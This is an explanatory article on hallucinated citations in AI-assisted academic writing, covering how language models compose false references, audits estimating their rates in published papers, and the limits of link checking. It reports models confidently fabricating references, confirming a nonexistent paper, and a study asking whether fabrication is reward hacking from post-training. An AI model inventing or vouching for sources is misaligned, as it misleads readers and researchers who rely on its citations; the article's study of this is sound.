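# Hallucinated citations in AI-assisted academic writing and the cost of checking them

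## What a hallucinated citation is and how a language model comes to write one

A hallucinated citation is a reference, written by a language model, that describes no real publication or gives a real one false identifying details. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers use them to draft literature reviews and reference lists, and some invented references have appeared in published papers. A reference should lead readers to the evidence for a statement. A false one may not, and its wording rarely shows that it is false, because models write false references in the same format and as fluently as true ones. Someone therefore has to check the references, which reduces the time saved by using the model.

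Chatbots have made up references since they first appeared. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 wrote and 18% of those GPT-4 wrote were to works that don't exist, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

### The parts of a reference

To show how a citation index reads a reference list, the librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, takes a paper by Henry Small on co-citation, the habit of later authors citing two documents together. Its reference has these parts:

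| Part | In this reference |
|---|---|
| Author | Small, H. |
| Year | 1973 |
| Title | Co-citation in the scientific literature (subtitle omitted) |
| Venue | Journal of the American Society for Information Science, volume 24, issue 4, pages 265–269 |
| DOI | 10.1002/asi.4630240406 |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a code that a publisher registers for one publication. The part before the slash identifies the organisation that registered it, here the publisher Wiley, and the publisher chooses the rest. In this DOI, the digits 024 and 04 repeat the volume and issue numbers, a kind of pattern that a model can imitate. The publisher also deposits a description of the publication with a registration agency, which for most journals is Crossref. A central service sends anyone who enters the code to the publication's current web page. Biomedical papers usually have a PubMed number as well.

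A bibliographic database is a searchable collection of such descriptions, with one record per publication. Crossref holds what publishers deposit, PubMed covers biomedicine, DBLP covers computer science, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar gather records across disciplines. None of them is complete. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found 87.4% of their artificial intelligence papers in DBLP but only 8.8% of their quantum computing papers. Still, references are unusual among the things a model writes, because the databases hold the correct value for nearly every field in a reference.

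### The forms a bad reference takes

Sometimes a language model invents the whole publication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in which a New York attorney filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was cited with a volume and page number from a real series of law reports.

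More often, a made-up reference borrows details from real work, which makes it a chimeric reference. Tay describes one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors, Williamson and Piattoeva, are real and had published on related topics in 2019 and 2020, but the paper does not exist. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have created it by misremembering a reference or merging two. The wider term "fabricated reference" covers any reference to a publication that does not exist, whether a person or a machine invented it.

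A model can also cite a real paper but get the details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, prints an entry for *K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA*. The entry has the right title and conference, but every author is wrong and the page range begins at 974, where no paper in those proceedings begins. Models can also get identifiers wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, report that a model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

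Lastly, a reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reproduces a case in which a model cited the right paper about SimpleQA, a factual question test, for claims that were partly made up. Such an unsupported citation does not meet the definition of a hallucinated one because the reference itself is correct, so checking the reference against a database will not reveal the problem.

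### Continuing a template

In training, a model processes a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that each next token (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a reference made of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ is therefore a product:

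$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

No factor in it stands for whether the paper exists.

Suppose a language model reaches a point in a text that needs a reference on machine translation. The citation format calls for a surname, and surnames that often appear near the topic get most of the probability. The chosen surname affects which coauthors are likely. The model then adds a year, title words common in the field, a venue where such papers appear, and a DOI with a familiar prefix and plausible digits. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this stitching, in which the model combines a famous author such as Vaswani, a leading conference such as NeurIPS and a few technical terms into one plausible entry. The model doesn't consult a database at any step. This hardly matters for a famous paper, because its reference appears so often in the training text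 that the most likely continuation is the correct one. For an obscure paper, the probability is spread over many reasonable continuations, and the model still picks one.

Xu and colleagues found evidence of this by giving a model the same request several times. The model tended to repeat real references and change false ones. On their overlap score, where 1 means the same set every time, GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for false ones.

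The pattern of errors also fits this explanation. Among references in which the model had named a real paper and given a working identifier, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the coauthors were invented. One would expect this from a model trained on text that mostly cites papers as "Smith et al.", because the first author's name appears at every mention and the other names appear only in reference lists.

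Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found the same weakness in nine open models, whose weights anyone can download. They collected 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. When asked for fifteen references at a time, every model got the authors right in fewer than 14% of its entries. Citation style made no measurable difference, but the first two entries in a list were the most accurate, and quality fell sharply after them. Xu and colleagues, who asked for 10, 20 or 30 references, found no consistent effect of length, perhaps because even a list of ten runs well past the few entries a model recalls best.

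### What happens inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal computation. Chen and colleagues ran references through one such model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and recorded its internal activity over each field, such as the author or title. They then trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to tell wrong fields from right ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a wrong field above a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. This suggests that the model's activity over a wrong author is largely different from its activity over a wrong title, and that the model seems to have no single internal marker for an invented reference.

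They then selected small groups of neurons associated with errors in each field and changed the strength of their activity. Silencing 224 "title" neurons, out of about 1.77 million, raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while silencing 224 random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Multiplying the title neurons' activity by four cut correct titles to 4.7%, but it also cut correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so part of the fall may reflect general damage to the model. The modest gains from silencing are better evidence. For venues, silencing reduced accuracy.

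Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie; here's what really happens inside ChatGPT* recounts another experiment, on why a model answers when it has nothing to recall. In Claude, Anthropic's model, one internal pathway produces a refusal, and features that respond to familiar names can override it. When researchers suppressed the refusal pathway and stimulated the "known entity" features for a fictional person, Michael Batkin, Claude gave a confident false answer. The same error can also happen without intervention, when a name is familiar enough to trigger an answer but the model lacks the detail. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper by other people.

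Post-training may push in the same direction. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models of both kinds. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, and asking for citations increased it by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models. One possible explanation is that training rewards confident guesses over admissions of ignorance, and rewards answers that look well sourced when nobody checks the sources. The result is compatible with this explanation but does not prove it. The study had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not, and the rest of the result could be explained by the models simply following the request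 for citations.

Chen and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version, using a set format that required both to give references. The two did about equally badly. Post-training therefore probably changes how readily a model writes references it cannot recall more than it changes what the model can recall.

### Thirteen models and forty fields

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and searched for each title in DBLP, Google Scholar and the wider web. Of the 331,809 references they could parse, 50.29% matched nothing closely enough to count as real. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.84% and GPT-5 at 50.92%. A hand check of 400 rejected references confirmed 392 of the rejections.

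The rate rose from 27.61% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The 2025 figure was almost inevitable, because the models came out between December 2024 and September 2025 and their training text contained few or no papers from that year. Without a lookup, a model can name a paper missing from its training text only by luck. Older papers have had more time to be mentioned in other texts, and the papers from 2000 that people still cite are often classics.

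Models also fabricate citations more often in thinly covered subjects, for the same reason. Averaged over the models, the rate was 28.80% in computational linguistics and 80.19% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the leftover category "other computer science". In medicine, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a study of GPT-4o in which 6% of references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

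These rates do not apply directly to ordinary use. The prompt required an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer or an apology, which raised the rates because a model that might have declined had to produce something. The check compared only titles, which lowered the rates because a real title with invented authors counted as valid. Several of the models were small, including ByteDance's, which had 7 billion parameters.

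The benchmark's result on web search is weaker still. Xu and colleagues turned on search through a third-party service, OpenRouter, and also added a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The average rate rose from 52.65% to 54.78%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. This is poor evidence that search does not help, because two things changed at once and the settings may not have used each company's own search system.

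### What has changed by late 2026

Newer models fabricate fewer references, and some decline to give one. In April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the reference that had been removed from each of 69 biomedical passages. Across all models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, which probably made the task harder than an ordinary request.

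The errors have also shifted from invented papers to wrong details about real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses and got every field right in 54.6%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 75.8% and 48.1%. So in roughly a quarter of their responses, these models cited a real paper but got some of its details wrong, which a quick search for the title would not have caught.

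The evidence on models from autumn 2026 comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai legal questions and counted citations of statute sections that do not exist. When answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon invented three of 3,995. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

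The gain among the top models is real, but statutes are much easier to cite correctly than research papers. A statute book is a closed collection with numbered sections, so a wrong guess within a real law will often match a section that exists. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the rates for academic papers, where the models of 2026 have done well mainly in small trials. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that all 44 references ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave for a single project were correct in every bibliographic field.

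### Why web search helps without ending the problem

When a model searches, the text it retrieves becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token. If a page shows the true title and authors, those become the most likely continuation, and the model makes fewer errors. The Decoder reports that search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors on research questions from 38.6% to 7%. But the model still writes the reference token by token, so it may not copy the page exactly. If the page lacks an issue number or a DOI, the model can generate one from its weights.

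Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for complete bibliographic entries, with search available. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, yet only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Of the individual fields within the entries, 92.7% were correct for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones.

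The two researchers take this slope as a sign that the models rely on memory even when they search. Part of the slope must also come from search engines being slow to index new papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026, even though its training predates both groups. Most of the failures were mild, with 10.1% of fields missing, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% taken from a different paper.

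Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models composed those addresses instead of taking them from search results. However, the archive is incomplete, and the models date from before 2026.

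Search can also lead a model to confirm a fake citation. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva paper. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed, but the source it gave was a journal page that only cited the paper.

Models make fewer citation errors when they write less of the citation themselves. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose their references from a set of records in the prompt, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records. Tay explains in a later article that some academic search tools label each retrieved record and have the model write only the label. Ordinary code then checks the label against the retrieved set and inserts the reference. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automated checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real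 papers with faulty metadata.

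## How many fabricated references to expect

Authors discard some of the references that a language model suggests and correct others, so published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than raw model output does. How likely a checker's warning is to be correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of references in a collection that are fabricated before checking. Suppose that 3 references in every 1,000 are fabricated, and that a checker catches all three but also flags 1% of the real ones. It will raise about ten false alarms for every three correct warnings. If 300 in every 1,000 were fabricated, the same checker would raise only seven false alarms for every 300 correct warnings.

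Estimates that several teams published in 2026 range from one affected paper in several hundred to one in twenty, largely because the teams counted different things.

### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most were preprints, which authors post before peer review. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% random sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal papers.

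The team extracted the title from each reference, searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for similar titles, and found matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works. After a second attempt at extracting the titles, 1.54% still had no match, and a search of Google Scholar found some of those.

The remainder are not all fabricated. Authors misspelled titles, software garbled them and databases missed obscure reports long before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the excess over it. If $u_0$ is the baseline and $u_t$ the unmatched rate in month $t$, the estimated rate of hallucinated citations is

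$$h_t = u_t - u_0$$

Suppose an archive receives 1,000,000 references a month. In a typical month of 2022, 8,000 of them (0.8%) match nothing. In August 2025, 12,000 (1.2%) match nothing. The estimated share of hallucinated citations is the increase, 1.2% − 0.8% = 0.4%, or 4,000 references. The calculation does not show which of the 12,000 unmatched references are hallucinated, so each has a one-in-three chance of being so.

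Using a regression instead of the simple subtraction, the team estimated the rates for August 2025 at 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 hallucinated citations that month. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimated 146,932 for the whole year. The yearly total is less certain than the four rates because PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August count, and that part is scaled up from the 10% sample.

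The method depends on the ordinary error rate staying constant, so it would overestimate the number of fabricated references if authors began to cite more material that databases miss. It also misses some fabricated references. The check compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, and the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva paper would probably pass this way. Zhao and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound.

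### Looking for individual fabrications

Before Topaz and colleagues tested models, members of the team audited references in published biomedical papers, and *The Lancet* published that audit in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the reference. After filters removed likely false alarms, the software searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if it existed under another identifier.

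Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million references checked were fabricated, across 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The share grew to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026, a tenfold increase from 2023. Tay distinguishes this from the twelvefold rise cited in many reports, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

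In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three computer science conferences on language processing. Software picked out references that seemed to cite a paper from one of these conferences or arXiv but had no close title match in the databases, and the researchers checked these by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no such paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two main details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. The number of papers with hallucinated references rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences.

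In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran an automated checker on papers accepted at three AI conferences and the computer security conference USENIX Security. They counted references to works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but ignored wrong years and venues. Usually less than 1% of references failed the check. Even so, roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two likely hallucinated references.

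The computing education audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, used a stricter test. Its researchers searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and counted only those with details they could show to be false. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference in that field, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 were in seven papers, 2.3% of the proceedings.

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference screening. The analysis covered a sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, across all subjects, from five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. In 22,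 the suspicious references were real, and 13 remained unclear.

| Audit | Papers and period | What counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, August 2025 | Title matches nothing, above the earlier baseline | Reference | 0.39% arXiv; 0.21% bioRxiv; 1.91% SSRN; 0.27% PubMed Central |
| *Lancet* audit, as Practical Neurology reports it | PubMed Central open-access papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | Record at the identifier differs, and no database holds the reference | Paper with at least one | 0.04% (2023); 0.22% (2025); 0.36% (early 2026) |
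| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | No such paper, or at least two main details wrong | Paper with at least one | 0.28% (2024); 2.59% (2025) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | No such work, or author list substantially wrong | Paper with at least two | About 5% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | Details shown by hand to be false | Paper with at least one | 2.3% |
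| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | No such publication, among the 100 most suspicious papers | Paper with at least one | About 1.6% |

### Why the rates differ

Two of the audits cover PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. The papers Zhao and colleagues sampled average 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% implies about 14 hallucinated citations per 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about 0.5 per 100 papers a few months later.

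Much of this gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references, 23% of the total, that the *Lancet* audit left out because they had no PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it can enter the audit only if the model supplied another paper's identifier or a publisher's software attached one by mistake. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the software is the usual source, since few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers. In either case, many invented references would have no identifier and would be left out.

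The *Lancet* team also measured precision but not recall. Precision, the share of flagged references that are fabricated, was 91%. Without recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software flags, nobody can tell how many it missed. The *Nature* analysis suggests that it missed many. Its hand-checked share for 2025, 1.6% of publications, is about seven times the *Lancet* figure for that year, although the journalists checked only 100 of the 4,000 publications. The comparison is rough, since the *Nature* sample included other fields. It also doesn't show that the much higher estimate by Zhao and colleagues is right, because their excess could include real works that the databases lack.

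The number of fabricated references found also depends on whether the check compares author names. The computing education audit confirmed 30 hallucinated references across all its venues. Of these, 13 were wholly invented and 17 had a real title with false details, which in every case included made-up author names. A check that compares only titles would have missed those 17, more than half of the total.

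Estimates of the share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with hallucinated references range from about 1% to about 5%, and differing definitions may account for the gap. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and listed 100 confirmed hallucinations in 51 of them, about 1%. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, likewise traced 100 fabricated citations to 53 papers. Russinovich and colleagues reported about 5%, even though they required two bad references per paper. They included wrong author lists and counted likely cases, whereas GPTZero listed only confirmed cases and left out others it found.

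Some audits also looked at only part of each reference list. Sakai and colleagues would have missed an invented journal article unless the reference mentioned arXiv or a language conference. The computing education audit checked only references that named a computing education venue or resembled a paper in the ACM Digital Library, a computing archive. Both therefore give minimum figures.

### What connects the rise to language models

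The timing is the clearest evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four archives. The computing education audit covered papers from 2021 onwards, but every hallucinated reference it confirmed was in a paper from 2025 or 2026.

The rise is also larger where authors use language models more. Zhao and colleagues estimated this use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that, across subfields, it had a correlation of 0.44 with the rate of hallucinated citations. Differences in estimated use therefore account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted wording also had higher rates.

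For a few papers, there is direct testimony about how a faulty reference got in. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found a garbled reference to his work in a dental journal. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting.

None of this shows that a model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* audit could not determine causes, and it names two possible contributors besides language models. The first is the growth of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. CIDRAP describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects from gene editing to gut microbes. Paper mills can use language models too, so the explanations overlap. The second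 is a change in which journals the database indexes. Adding journals with weaker checks would raise the average rate even if no author's habits changed. This is a weaker explanation for the preprint archives, where the rate also rose.

Authors can also copy a false reference without using a model. Sakai and colleagues point out that Google Scholar and reference managers may already contain false entries, and they advise against penalising authors based on a hallucinated citation alone.

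The steepest growth began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the reason for this is less clear. The *Lancet* paper points to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a submission. That cannot be the whole reason, because the timing is much the same in preprint archives, which don't have this delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants made the difference. Search lowers a model's error rate, but it may also have led many more authors to take references from a model, which would increase the total number of fabricated references.

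### One or two bad references in most affected papers

In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references. The other 246 papers had three or more each and together contained between 738 and 1,482, or 18% to 37% of all the fabricated references. The lower figure assumes that each of the 246 had exactly three, and the upper figure assumes that every other affected paper had only one. In the most extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

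Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN was a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. In small samples, a few papers can dominate the count. İlter (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026) found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in survey papers, 11 of them in two papers.

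Because of this pattern, spot checks work well for the worst papers but poorly for typical ones. If only one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, an editor who looks up five has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. In the urinary surgery paper, five lookups would find at least one fabrication more than 99% of the time.

Papers with more unmatched titles are more likely to contain a hallucinated citation. Sakai and colleagues confirmed one in only 5.5% of papers with one unmatched title, 61% of those with four, and 100% of those with nine or more. A single unmatched title usually results from a parsing error or a gap in the database, but these problems rarely occur many times in one reference list.

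### Who writes them

Less experienced authors cite hallucinated references more often. Zhao and colleagues compared affected papers with others from the same field and time, and counted what each paper's last author had published up to 2022. For affected papers, that count was 62% lower on arXiv, 63% lower on bioRxiv, 73% lower on SSRN and 27% lower in PubMed Central. The result was similar for other author positions. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output, so the group most prone to the error now writes many more papers than before.

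Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list. Among fields, social science and computer science had the highest rates.

A journal's standing is a poor guide to how many fabricated references to expect. In PubMed Central, the most cited tenth of journals had clearly lower rates and the least cited tenth clearly higher ones, but between them the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Retraction Watch that the fabrications were concentrated at large open-access publishers. But the audit covered only open-access papers, so it provides no evidence that subscription journals do better.

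Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in that audit, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which could explain part or all of the difference.

### Choosing a base rate

Estimates by Zhao and colleagues suggest a fabrication rate of about 0.3% of references as a starting point for published papers in most fields. At that rate, lists of 40 references contain one fabrication for every eight papers on average. For working papers in social science and law, the rate is closer to 2%, or about one in every 50 references. The count will likely be higher if it also includes real titles with invented authors.

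These figures describe 2025, and the rate may have changed since. In the *Lancet* audit, fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose only from 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026, but the 2026 figure covers seven weeks, which is too short a period to show that growth is slowing. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, note that the final checks for ACL 2026 found citations of nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

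The expected rate is higher for manuscripts that nobody has screened. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. If real fabrications follow the same ratio, the base rate for submissions would be around 3%. The rate can be much higher at a single journal. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. When a model has just written a reference list from memory, tens of per cent of the references are likely to be fabricated, even with many of the models released in 2026.

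## What a 200 status code does and does not prove

The quickest way to check a reference is to open its link. A program can do this for a whole reference list by requesting each address and reading the status code, a three-digit number in the web server's response. A code of 404 means that the server found nothing at the address. A code of 200 means that the request succeeded, but the page may not contain the paper, or may contain a different paper from the one in the reference. Many checkers still treat 200 as a sign that the reference is sound.

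### One request and its response

A web address names a server and a path on that server. To test an address, a checker sends the server a short request containing a method, the path and some headers. The method is usually GET, which requests the page, or HEAD, which requests only the information about it. The headers give details such as the type of browser and the formats it accepts. The server's software determines the response, which has a status code, its own headers and, for a GET request, a body, which is the page itself.

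RFC 9110, the 2022 HTTP standard, defines a 200 status code as one that "indicates that the request has succeeded", as quoted in parlov's *2xx Successful*. For a GET request, the body represents the "target resource", meaning whatever the server provides at that address. A 200 therefore shows that the server returned a page for the address, but not what the page contains.

According to Google's guide for website owners, when the company's crawler receives a 200, it passes "whatever it received" to another system, which examines the content and may classify the page as an error message.

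The headers don't help much either. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) prints the headers from one error page. They give the code 200, the type (an ordinary web page) and a length of 37,210 bytes, and nothing in them distinguishes the page from a normal article. A checker that sends only HEAD requests never receives the page itself, so it can't detect the error message. Rao and colleagues' link checker, urlhealth, sends a HEAD request first and labels a URL "live" if it returns 200.

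### From a DOI to the publisher's page

Many references give a DOI, which leads to the publisher's site through the central service doi.org. As *DOI® Resolution Documentation* explains, the service looks up the DOI in a registry, the Handle System, to find the web address the publisher has stored there. It then sends the browser a redirect, an instruction to request that address. If the registry has no such DOI, the service displays a page headed "DOI Name Not Found".

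*On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web* (Klein and Balakireva, 2020) traces the redirects for a chapter in a Springer book. The first redirect comes from doi.org and leads to Springer's site. Springer's server then redirects the browser to a secure version of the same address, and again to its landing page for the chapter, which returns 200. The publisher therefore controls everything after the first redirect, including the final status code.

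The redirect from doi.org is better evidence than the final 200. It shows that someone registered the DOI, because doi.org had an address for it. The 200 shows only that the publisher's server sent a page. A checker that follows redirects automatically and keeps only the last status code has no record of the redirect.

The last code also depends on how and from where the checker sends the request. Klein and Balakireva tested 10,000 DOIs drawn at random from 93 million that the Internet Archive had crawled. They requested each DOI in four ways: a HEAD request, a plain GET request, a GET request with the headers a browser would send, and a request from a program-controlled Chrome browser. They did this once from a rented Amazon server and once from inside their own institution, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which subscribes to some of the publishers. The table gives the share of requests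 that ended in a success code (any code in the 200s).

| Request | From the Amazon server | From the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| HEAD | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Plain GET | 53.1% | 76.1% |
| GET with browser headers | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Chrome | 87.8% | 90.2% |

Only 48.3% of the DOIs returned a success code to all four requests from the Amazon server, compared with 66.9% from the laboratory. About 40% of the plain GET requests from the Amazon server ended on a redirect code, although a redirect should always lead to another address. Access also mattered in the laboratory tests, where 84.3% of DOIs for content under subscription succeeded every time, compared with 64.4% of the others.

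The DOIs were the same throughout, so most of the variation must come from the publishers' servers. A failed request is therefore weak evidence against a reference. The experiment also does not show that the successful requests reached the right paper, because Klein and Balakireva recorded the status codes and left the contents of the pages for later work. The rates may have changed since 2020.

### Pages that return 200 without the paper

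A soft 404 is a page that returns the code 200 but shows an error message or other content in place of what is missing. Google lists several causes, including a broken database connection, a missing script and an internal search that finds nothing. Some sites redirect requests for missing pages to the home page or a search page. This may help a human visitor, but a checker records the resulting 200 as a success.

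The usual test for soft 404s is to request an address that cannot exist and see what the site returns. The 2011 study did this by requesting an invalid version of each address it tested. If the server returned an error code for the altered address, the site reported missing pages properly, so the original page was not a soft 404. If the server returned a page almost identical to the original, the study discarded the original as a soft 404.

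For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched pages from about 1,500 websites and from 4,795 addresses that AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions, over three days in October 2026. Zhang also requested a path of 16 random characters from the websites. Of the sites that responded to this request, 13.1% returned 200.

If a language model's invented addresses were spread evenly over sites like these, about one in eight would pass a status check. The rate for academic publishers could differ, since Zhang did not test the cited sources' sites with random paths. According to Zhang, Bar-Yossef and colleagues found in 2004 that about 29% of the dead links in their sample were soft 404s, and Prieto and colleagues later found that 7.35% of servers returned 200 for unknown pages. The three studies sampled different things, so they don't show a trend.

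Reading a page does not always reveal that it is a soft 404. Of 172 soft 404s among Zhang's pages, a language model classed 98 as error or substitute pages and 28 as genuine content. It misclassified the 28 because a home page or a list of articles looks normal on its own. Only comparing the page with the requested address shows that it is the wrong one.

A page can also arrive without its main text. Many sites first send a shell with menus and a footer, then use scripts in the browser to fetch the article. A simple checker doesn't run scripts, so it receives only the shell. Shells and incomplete pages were the most common problem on the general websites that Zhang tested.

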